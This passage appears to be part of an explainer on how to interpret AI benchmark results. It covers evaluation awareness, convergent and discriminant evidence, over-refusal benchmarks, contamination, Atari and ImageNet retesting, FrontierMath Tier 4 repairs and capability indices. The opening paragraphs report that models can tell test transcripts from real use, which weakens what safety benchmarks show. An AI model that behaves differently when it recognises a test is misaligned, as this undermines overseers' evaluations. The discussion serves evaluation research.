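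A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the percentages above are minimums. Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real-use transcript between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In all three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

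These results show what models can detect when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted. The results also depend on the source of the real-use transcripts. On average, each model that Li and colleagues compared on this point rated transcripts from one Claude model as the most like real use. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's detectability next to its scores. If almost every model recognises a safety benchmark as a test, a low rate of bad behaviour on it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

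### Evidence from correlations

Each of these checks targets a particular flaw, but correlations between tests can show that something is wrong even when nobody knows what to look for.

- *Convergent evidence*: tests of the same ability rank systems in a similar order.
- *Discriminant evidence*: tests of different abilities agree less closely than tests of the same one.
- *Predictive evidence*: the score forecasts something outside the test that the ability ought to affect, such as later performance at work.

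Suppose two new multiple-choice tests, P and Q, are both meant to measure reasoning. The table shows how strongly the ranking of models on each test correlates with four other results. The figures are invented.

| Compared with | Test P | Test Q |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasoning test, with written answers | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| A knowledge test, multiple-choice | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A knowledge test, with written answers | 0.35 | 0.30 |
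| Success at planning projects six months later | 0.60 | 0.25 |

P shows the pattern one would hope for. Q agrees best with the multiple-choice knowledge test but doesn't agree with the written one, so it more likely measures skill at multiple-choice questions than knowledge. Models can pick up that skill through practice with the format. Without the third row, we couldn't tell these two explanations apart. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed this kind of grid, in which every ability is measured by every method, in 1959.

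Real comparisons are rarely so complete. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchBrowser* that the top models on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on text-completion questions about the same religion. The two tests converge poorly, but they differ in both questions and format, so either could be responsible.

Strong agreement between tests can also be misleading, since differences in model size are enough to make most tests agree. Sühr and colleagues suggest that agreement between "intelligence" tests may reflect little more than the amount of computation used in pretraining.

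### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results of these checks on real benchmarks. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety concepts such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median one, and four on which a model's rank seemed to depend on how it formatted its answers.

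Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently. But they often agreed just as well with benchmarks for other capabilities, and the results gave no good reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. A high rank on a reasoning benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model is generally capable, but much weaker evidence that it is good at reasoning in particular.

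Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Many correlations between benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, were close to zero or negative, so a model could rank high on one bias benchmark and low on another. A buyer therefore can't treat one bias score as a summary of the rest. The benchmarks may still be well made, because "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things.

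Benchmarks for one pair of safety concepts, refusal and over-refusal, worked as their designers intended. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that turn down harmless requests, which ordinary refusal benchmarks miss. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal.

Format also affected how closely benchmarks agreed, though the size of the effect depended on how formats were classified. Desai and colleagues took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal and estimated how well a shared label and a shared format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. When they used three formats (multiple choice, written answers that must match a key, and written answers that a language model judges), both helped, and format was the stronger predictor (0.28 against 0.14). When they used only two categories, benchmarks with a language model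 as judge and all others, the estimate for format rose to 0.53 and a shared label no longer helped.

BBQ, a benchmark for bias, shows how a single test can confuse bias with poor reasoning. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so readers could mistake better reasoning for less bias.

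Desai and colleagues chose the labels themselves and didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing capabilities, so a more precise analysis might still separate reasoning from knowledge. The main patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't seem to be specific to one generation of models.

### Opposite verdicts on economic benchmarks

Firms increasingly choose models by their scores on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. In August 2026, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* examined whether four of these benchmarks measure anything that general tests miss. Zhu used public leaderboard data on 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks studied.

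The structural test used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of patterns, called factors, behind many sets of scores. The main factor accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The next accounted for as much as 0.9 of a benchmark, less than the 1.57 that Zhu required to rule out chance. Only one factor met this requirement, even after an adjustment for release dates, so the economic benchmarks had no separate factor.

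The predictive test held out one economic benchmark at a time and forecast the models' scores on it from the other 11. Forecasts based on the average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, while forecasts based on three factors summarising them explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, which suggests that a single general score leaves out some information that helps predict performance.

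Both verdicts can be right because they concern different questions. Pupils' marks might depend mostly on general ability, while pupils with a good ear do slightly better in both music and French. Among 96 pupils, that effect may be too weak to stand out as a second factor across all subjects, but knowing that a pupil is unusually good at music could still improve a forecast of their French mark.

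The predictive result shows that the whole set of benchmarks measures more than one thing, but not that the economic benchmarks share an ability of their own. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three were still among the predictors, and using three factors also improved the forecasts for most of the non-economic benchmarks. Hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a better test of whether they share an ability, but Zhu didn't run it. The advantage of using three factors also reversed with another family of forecasting methods, although those methods fitted the data worse.

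Neither test provides predictive evidence as defined in the table above, because both use only data from the leaderboard. A firm still needs to find out whether the scores predict performance on its own work. It should also compare models released at about the same time, because release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor.

### What benchmark papers report

Few benchmark developers run checks like these. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

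| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that only argued for their design, for example by saying that the tasks were realistic. Almost half of the definitions that papers gave were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

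Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The most useful one for finding unknown problems is to study the wrong answers. If most failures on a reasoning test come from badly formatted answers, the test largely measures formatting. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example. Its creators say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic. Bean and colleagues would measure these demands separately. They consider the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics but are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

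The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Its percentages also depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### The dispute over human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue against giving AI systems the tests of reasoning and personality that psychologists have spent decades validating for people. Psychologists select and score the items using responses from a particular group of people, and the scores have their established meaning only for that group. Using such a test on a model assumes measurement invariance, meaning that each item works the same way for models as for those people, and researchers need to check this first.

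A model can get a human-like score on a personality test even when the score means very little. Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a scale of 1 to 5. It gets 4 for agreeing that it is talkative and 2 for agreeing that it is quiet, because the scoring reverses the second item. Its average is 3, which is within the range of 2.89 to 3.66 that Sühr and colleagues give for average human scores across five traits. Earlier work by Sühr and colleagues found this sort of constant answering in real models.

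Exams have a related problem. A person who passes the bar exam usually has professional habits that the exam doesn't test, such as not inventing court cases, but a model may pass without them. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated.

People who give human tests to AI models often just want to compare the models with people. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's exam results with those of human candidates. Strachan and colleagues gave models and people the same tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be informative. A claim that a model answers these questions as well as most candidates is task-oriented, and the scores can support it. The further claim that the model has the trait the test measures in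 people is problematic.

Their alternative, tests designed specifically for AI, is still mostly a research programme. They list open questions, including whether one model corresponds to one person or to a whole population, and which traits usefully distinguish models. An evaluator who can't wait for the answers can limit the conclusion to the questions the model was asked.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that testers need a theory of an ability before they build a test for it. The theory takes the form of a nomological network, a statement of how the ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. For example, testers might propose that reasoning covers logic problems and number sequences, rises with working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), and has little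 to do with emotional intelligence. They then build benchmarks for the separate tasks, combine them into a score for reasoning, and check whether the correlations match those in the network.

Suppose models with high reasoning scores turn out to have poor working memory. Either the benchmarks are faulty or the theory doesn't fit models, and the correlations can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their makers are only beginning to validate them.

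Freiesleben also defends starting from theories of human ability. People who hear that a model can reason will expect of it what they would expect of a person who can reason, so the technical meaning should stay close to the ordinary one. Sühr and colleagues want evidence before anyone attributes a human trait to a model. In practice the two positions are fairly close. Freiesleben accepts that the network of predictions for models may end up different from the one for humans, and Sühr and colleagues also want tests that fit into such a network.

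Correlations are hard to interpret without a theory, which is a strong argument for having one. The 12 benchmarks in Zhu's study had an average correlation of 0.79. We can't judge whether that is too high for tests of different abilities without first specifying how closely those abilities should be related.

### Ability profiles

Even when a test measures exactly the intended ability, an average score depends on the mix of easy and hard items, as with Burden's mazes. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) imagine an agent that has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. If the tester adds 1,000 easy trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it succeeds in all of them, its success rate rises from 50% to 95%, though it is no better at finding its way.

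To address this, they describe each item by what it demands and record how success changes with those demands. They applied this method to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with tasks based on animal cognition, using 99 simple tasks in which the agent had to reach a reward. The reward should be harder to reach when it is smaller, farther away or behind the agent. Its colour and whether it is on the left or right should make no difference.

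The tester groups the tasks by size and distance and calculates the agent's success rate in each group. These rates form a profile of the agent's ability. Averaging them with equal weight gives an overall score that doesn't rise when someone adds more easy tasks to an existing group.

A profile can also predict success in a setting with a different mix of tasks. In this invented example, two agents have the same average on a test with equal numbers of near and far rewards. All figures are percentages.

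| | Near rewards | Far rewards | Test average | Forecast if 80% of rewards are near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent J | 90 | 10 | 50 | 74 |
| Agent K | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Burnell and colleagues found a similar pair of real agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion. Their success rates were similar, but Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern of reward size or distance. Juohmaru would be the safer choice for someone who can keep the tasks within its limits. Sparklemotion also did fairly well when the reward was on its left and poorly when it was on its right. Such a difference, which an average would have hidden, suggests that an agent has learned something other than how to reach rewards.

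The accuracy of a profile depends on which demands it includes. In the Animal-AI data, size, distance and position each correlated only weakly with success (between 0.13 and 0.20, ignoring the sign), so other things must have mattered too. Distant rewards also tended to be behind the agent, which makes it hard to tell whether distance or position caused a failure. For language models, it is also difficult to build a profile that covers many kinds of task, because each scale of demand must mean the same thing in all of them.

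## Deciding what earlier benchmark results still show

An ability profile requires a record of which items a system solved, but most old results are available only as a single number in a table. The reader has to work out what that number still supports. People may have used it to support any of three claims.

- *The task claim*: the system did this task, this well, under these conditions.
- *The ranking claim*: the system was better than certain others.
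- *The ability claim*: the system had a general ability, such as visual recognition or reasoning.

The task claim stays valid longest because it describes what a program did in a particular test, and systems trained later can't change that. The claim fails only if the record is wrong (because of a faulty answer key, for example) or omits conditions that mattered.

A ranking claim also requires comparable preparation and test conditions across the systems ranked. It can hold among a group of old systems but fail when a newer one is added.

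The claim that a good score shows an ability becomes unreliable first. It assumes that a system without the ability would have scored badly, but training towards the test gives developers another way to get a good score. An old system's score is still evidence of ability if nobody trained it that way, but readers can no longer assume that every system reaching that score has the ability. Conclusions from low scores also go out of date quickly, because "no AI can do this" applies only to the systems and conditions of the year it was written.

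### Atari scores under different rules

Machado and colleagues reviewed how researchers tested on the Atari platform, which hundreds of papers had used by then. The table lists the main differences they found and what they recommended.

| Condition | Versions in use | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | A fixed number of episodes, or of frames | Frames, including those the agent skips |
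| End of a practice episode | When the player loses a life, or when the game is over | When the game is over |
| Games used to tune settings | A few, all of them, or each game separately | A few, kept apart from the rest |
| Score reported | After training, the best during training, or the average over all of training | The average of the last 100 episodes, at several points in training |
| Randomness | None, random starts, or several kinds of random timing | Randomly repeated actions |

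Some of these choices favour particular agents. In many games a good player survives longer, so an agent that learns early gets more practice from 5,000 episodes than a slow learner, which can widen its lead. Reporting the best network found during training, as Mnih and colleagues did for DQN, hides any later collapse. In the game Centipede, a rival method reached a high score early and then lost most of it.

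The last row matters most for the ability claim. The original console had no source of random numbers, so the same actions always led to the same result, and an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Some of the platform's designers wrote a program called the Brute to show this. It stores the sequences it has tried, follows the best one and occasionally tries a random change. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

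Machado and colleagues propose a remedy called sticky actions. At each time step, the platform has a 0.25 probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence soon gets out of step with the game, while an agent that responds to the screen can correct itself. Machado and colleagues trained both kinds of agent for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions.

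| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, the ranking of the Brute and DQN reverses under the new rules. No single correction factor could convert old scores into new ones, because on Asterix the Brute lost over 95% of its score and DQN lost about 11%. Old agents could be retested if their code had survived. For the rest, the published scores still supported claims about performance on the task, but not comparisons with agents tested under the new rules.

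DQN comes out of this fairly well. The original experiments had some protection against memorising, since each test game began with a random period of inactivity, but Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well under that rule. Sticky actions are a harder test, and DQN hardly suffered. (It could still have learned only the situations it kept meeting, as the experiments with generated levels suggest.)

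They also trained DQN five times on each of 60 games and compared it with a simpler learner that used hand-designed descriptions of the screen. The original DQN results came from a single run per game. After 200 million frames, each method was ahead on about the same number of games. After 10 million, DQN was ahead on fewer than a fifth of them. The claim that DQN plays many Atari games well after long training therefore still holds, but whether it is the better learner depends on the amount of training.

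### Image tests made again from scratch

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs, and a classifier has to name what each one shows. Researchers had been tuning their models against the same test images for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from the original sources and gave the people who checked the labels the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Here are the accuracies of five of the ImageNet models, in per cent.

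| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

The obvious suspicion is that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate *L* into three parts:

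*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S*′) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D*′)] + [*L*(*D*′) − *L*(*S*′)].

*S* is the old test set and *D* is the distribution its images came from, while *S*′ and *D*′ are their new counterparts. The first bracket is the effect of tuning on the old test set, the second is any difference between the two distributions, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for at most about one percentage point.

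A single model can't separate tuning from a difference in the images, but a series of models can. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning, so if tuning were to blame, their gains should have shrunk on the new images. The gains grew instead. The new ImageNet accuracy was roughly

1.11 × (old accuracy) − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.69. Tuning could still have cost every model about the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, but that would leave the ranking intact.

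Their explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed in how many of the label-checkers had picked each image as an example of its class.

| Average share of checkers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
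| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A small decision about which photographs to keep changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the standard image classifiers of the time) made after AlexNet. An old result of 83% accuracy therefore supports a sound task claim about the images used in that test, but it is a poor estimate of accuracy on images that other people collect.

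The ranking claim holds up much better, but only for models whose original scores were well apart. PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet, for example, disappeared. The claim that classifiers saw as well as people holds up worst. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images on which models did worst as they did on the old images, so whatever made those images harder for models did not make them harder for people.

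### Rankings when the training data differ

Recht and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about trusting old rankings of language models on this basis. They offer two explanations for the absence of overfitting. One is that the field produced only a narrow range of models, because everyone trained similar networks in similar ways on the same fixed training set. The networks also shared many of their mistakes on CIFAR-10. The other explanation is that researchers learn too little from each test result to overfit badly. Recht and colleagues say their experiments give little ground for preferring the first explanation to the second.

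Neither explanation applies strongly to language models. Their developers choose different training data, and a model trained on the test items has learned far more about them than a researcher learns from an accuracy figure. A remade test preserves the ranking if it lowers every model's score by a similar amount, but on GSM1k, the rewritten arithmetic test, some model families lost up to 8% and others almost nothing. A five-point lead on the original problems could easily reverse. The comparison of models from before and after November 2023 supports the same conclusion, since equal practice removed most of the newer models' lead.

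An earlier ranking should still hold among models that shared their training data, such as several sizes of one family. Before relying on an earlier ranking of models from different developers, an evaluator needs to test them on fresh items or prepare them equally for the test. Some evidence from image recognition supports equal preparation. Recht and colleagues report that Kornblith and colleagues retrained ImageNet models on other datasets and found that the better models usually stayed ahead.

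### What an ARC-AGI-1 score meant in 2020, in 2024 and later

The test rules changed for Atari, and the test items changed for ImageNet. ARC-AGI-1 kept the same kind of grid puzzle, but the systems taking it changed so much that equal scores no longer meant the same thing. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this history.

The winning program in the 2020 competition, which had 913 teams, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. It searched through combinations of hand-written operations, such as mirroring a grid or recolouring a shape, for one that turned every example input into its output. A library of 100 operations (an invented figure) already allows 100 million sequences of four, so the score depends heavily on whether somebody included the right operation. Because this is a programmed system, its 20% is mostly evidence about its programmers and their computing time, and doesn't show that it was a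 fifth of the way to human reasoning.

In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% on the private set using test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on each puzzle's few examples before it answers. Because the system does some of the rule-finding during the test, the score is better evidence of an ability to learn, though the network's prior knowledge also contributes. If a customer freezes the weights, the score no longer applies to the system they are using.

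Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, keep their weights fixed and write out a long chain of reasoning for each puzzle. ARC-AGI-1's organisers say it was the only test at the time to pinpoint the arrival of these models. They point out that base models, which answer without such reasoning, still did badly on it in March 2026, even though the public puzzles had been available for over six years.

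That contrast is good evidence that reading about the puzzles isn't enough to solve them. It's weaker evidence that reasoning alone made the difference, because a reasoning model's developer may also have given it a lot of practice on generated puzzles, and developers of later models had more opportunity to do so. A score of 50% from a search program would therefore show that its library was well chosen, and the same score from test-time training would show that the method can learn from a few examples. From a recent reasoning model, it could reflect general reasoning, practice on ARC puzzles or both.

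The claims about task performance all still hold. The ranking also holds, in that the 2024 entry solved more private puzzles than the 2020 entry. But nobody can treat the trend in scores as the growth of a single ability.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and saturation

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, two of them public. The best score then was about 5%. The Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. It also says that Epoch AI now considers the tier saturated.

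The rise is real, but it isn't a rise on one unchanged test.

| Model | Score | Version | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | About 5% | 1 | A tenth of the later token budget |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 | Ran in its web app, with search, and people graded the answers |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 1 | Three of 48 answers lost to connection errors and marked wrong |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 | Tested before its release |
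| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 | Repaired problems |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 | Repaired problems |

Epoch AI raised the token budget for Tier 4 tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May 2026, it announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. The figure had risen to 42% by the time the second version appeared in June. For Tier 4, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and seven removed ones, which leaves 41 private problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of them, for a score of 97.6%.

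If all 19 of those faults caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4. The true ceiling may be higher, since some of the faults may not have affected the marking. Even so, part of GPT-5.4 Pro's shortfall came from the answer key, so its score of 38% doesn't show that it was stuck on nearly two thirds of the problems.

An earlier estimate about the easier tiers has the same weakness. Epoch AI had pooled 127 runs of several models and concluded that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within their reach. Some of the problems that no run solved may have had no correct answer to find. (ChatGPT Agent, the only model in that comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that none of the others did, so the limit depended on the tools as well.)

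As with ImageNet, the rankings held up better than the scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the repaired version while the rankings stayed similar. Narrow leads were always weak evidence that one model was better than another, though. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro's record of 13% was one problem ahead of the next-highest score.

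*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation both to more competent models and to the likely presence of test data in training. Tier 4 problems could have leaked this way, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version, with solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the ones it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, and a leak would have favored the problems OpenAI could see. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in all, so it missed at most one of those that Epoch AI held back. A leak through OpenAI's access can't explain that, although practice on other research-level problems could have helped.

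GPT-6 Astra, at the top of the table, is one right answer short of a perfect score, and the last few errors on a benchmark can reflect flaws in the items as much as limits of the models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of an accidental trick question in GSM8K that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong and that people get wrong too. The old results lower down the table are still useful, since scores of 13% and 38% distinguish two models that took the same version.

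Harder problems can also remain after models saturate a benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and required a computer-checked proof or disproof of each. With a budget of $300 a problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. AI systems had already settled several open problems elsewhere by then, so the 3% describes what one model did alone at that price.

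### Steps for rereading an old result

1. *Recover the version and the conditions.* Find the benchmark's version, the date, the scoring rule, the budget, the number of runs and what happened to failed ones. Costa labels every score with the version and date for this reason. Check later change logs for errors in the items.
2. *Establish what training was possible.* Compare the date when the test items became public with the date of the system's training, and find out who had private access and whether anyone tuned the system on the test. Often the answer will be incomplete. In Costa's audit of 62 systems, there was no public estimate of even the amount of training computation for 19 of the 27 closed ones.
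3. *Rerun the old system if it survives.* Use the current version and conditions, and ideally the old ones too. If only its answers survive, mark them again with the corrected key. If neither does, run a surviving system of the same period under both sets of conditions, which gives a rough idea of how much they matter.
4. *Restate the claim.* Write down what the system did, then decide separately whether the ranking and the ability claim still hold.

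Epoch AI's repairs in January 2026 involved two kinds of rerun. One Tier 4 problem had a fault in the marking program, so staff marked the stored answers again. Another had a fault in its wording, so it needed new answers. Staff reran that problem for every model that had scored over 10%, which saved money and left the lowest entries in the table unchanged.

It also helps to check whether old results that agree are independent. Of the 71 numerical results in Costa's audit, 52 came from one programme at METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Shared tasks and methods can bias all 52 in the same direction.

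### Grok 4's 2% from July 2025

One of those lowest entries is xAI's Grok 4, which the old Tier 4 table lists at 2%, with a standard error of 2 points.

Grok 4 was tested on the first version, which had 48 private problems, so its 2% score represents one correct answer. The token budget was a tenth of the later one. The connection failed on eight problems, and because the test was urgent, Epoch AI sent these straight to marking, which generally counts them as wrong. The published error margin doesn't account for these failures. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. At its actual rate of about one in 40, it would have gained about 0.2 correct answers, so the failures probably lowered its score very little.

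Grok 4 had almost certainly never seen the problems in the private set. The set dates from 1 July 2025, the model's name carries the date 9 July, and OpenAI was the only developer with access to any of the problems. Grok 4 may have been trained on other hard mathematics, but that would tend to raise its score, which is close to the lowest possible.

If xAI still serves that version of the model, the useful test is to rerun it on the 41 repaired problems with the full token budget and retries for failed connections. Regrading its old answers would help only where the answer key was wrong but the question was sound.

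In July 2025, Grok 4 solved one of 48 research-level problems. It had a small token budget, eight of its attempts were spoiled, and up to 19 of the problems were faulty. Its rank means little because the best model that month had solved only two or three. One short run on a flawed test doesn't show that Grok 4 couldn't do research mathematics.

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is more robust. Even if Grok 4 had really been right on all 19 faulty problems and would have solved all eight spoiled ones, it would have scored 28 out of 48, or 58%, against GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%. The larger token budget might account for some of the remaining gap, but only a rerun could show how much.

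## Putting results from different tests and years on one scale

Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra at least took two versions of the same test, but many pairs of systems have no test in common, because evaluators stop using a benchmark once the leading models saturate it. Comparing average scores doesn't help, since a system that took only hard tests will look weak. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated such comparisons and found that averages failed worst when many scores were missing and the items differed greatly in difficulty.

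The usual remedy is linking, which places scores from different tests on one scale using items or test-takers that the tests share.

### Shared items and shared test-takers

Test makers can keep some questions from an old test in a new one. These are called shared items. If this year's systems do better on them than last year's did, the systems have probably improved. The makers can also work out how hard the new questions are compared with the shared ones. School exams often use this method. It is risky with AI because the old questions are the most likely to be in the training data.

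With shared test-takers, the same systems take both tests. If they all score lower on the new test, it is harder, and the size of the drop shows by how much. Equating is a strict form of linking that makes scores on two tests interchangeable. It requires both tests to measure the same thing, but AI researchers use the word more loosely.

Costa tried linking two pairs of tests through shared systems. Seven systems had taken both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. If one system's time horizon was twice another's on version 1.0, it was about 2.3 times the other's on version 1.1, so no single conversion factor would work for every system. For MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, a gap of one percentage point between systems on MMLU became about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, but in log odds (the logarithm of the success rate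 divided by the failure rate), gaps stayed almost the same size.

Only six systems had scores on both MMLU tests. Costa estimates that it would take about 23 to 31 such systems to reliably detect a 10% stretch in the scale.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. In the simplest one, a test-taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

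*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. Rearranging the formula gives

log odds of success = θ − *b*,

so a difference in log odds on the same item is a difference in ability.

An evaluator starts with a table of which systems solved which items, and a computer finds the system abilities and item difficulties that best fit it. The table can have gaps, because each system needs to share only some items with others. *Messier* (2026) fits this model to AI agents' results, separately for five kinds of work, including programming and research. It leaves out tasks on which every attempt had the same result. If every system solves a task, the evaluator can tell that it is easy but not how easy.

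### A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ(α · (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The slope is shallower when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions than when its questions are all about equally hard.

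They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* would change none of the predicted scores, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The fit uses no release dates or amounts of computation, so the rise over time comes from the scores.

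The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version that Epoch AI keeps up to date. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about where the model belongs on the scale.

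The ECI's treatment of slopes is easiest to see with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own level well, and WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

### Current scores and the trend

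These scores are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

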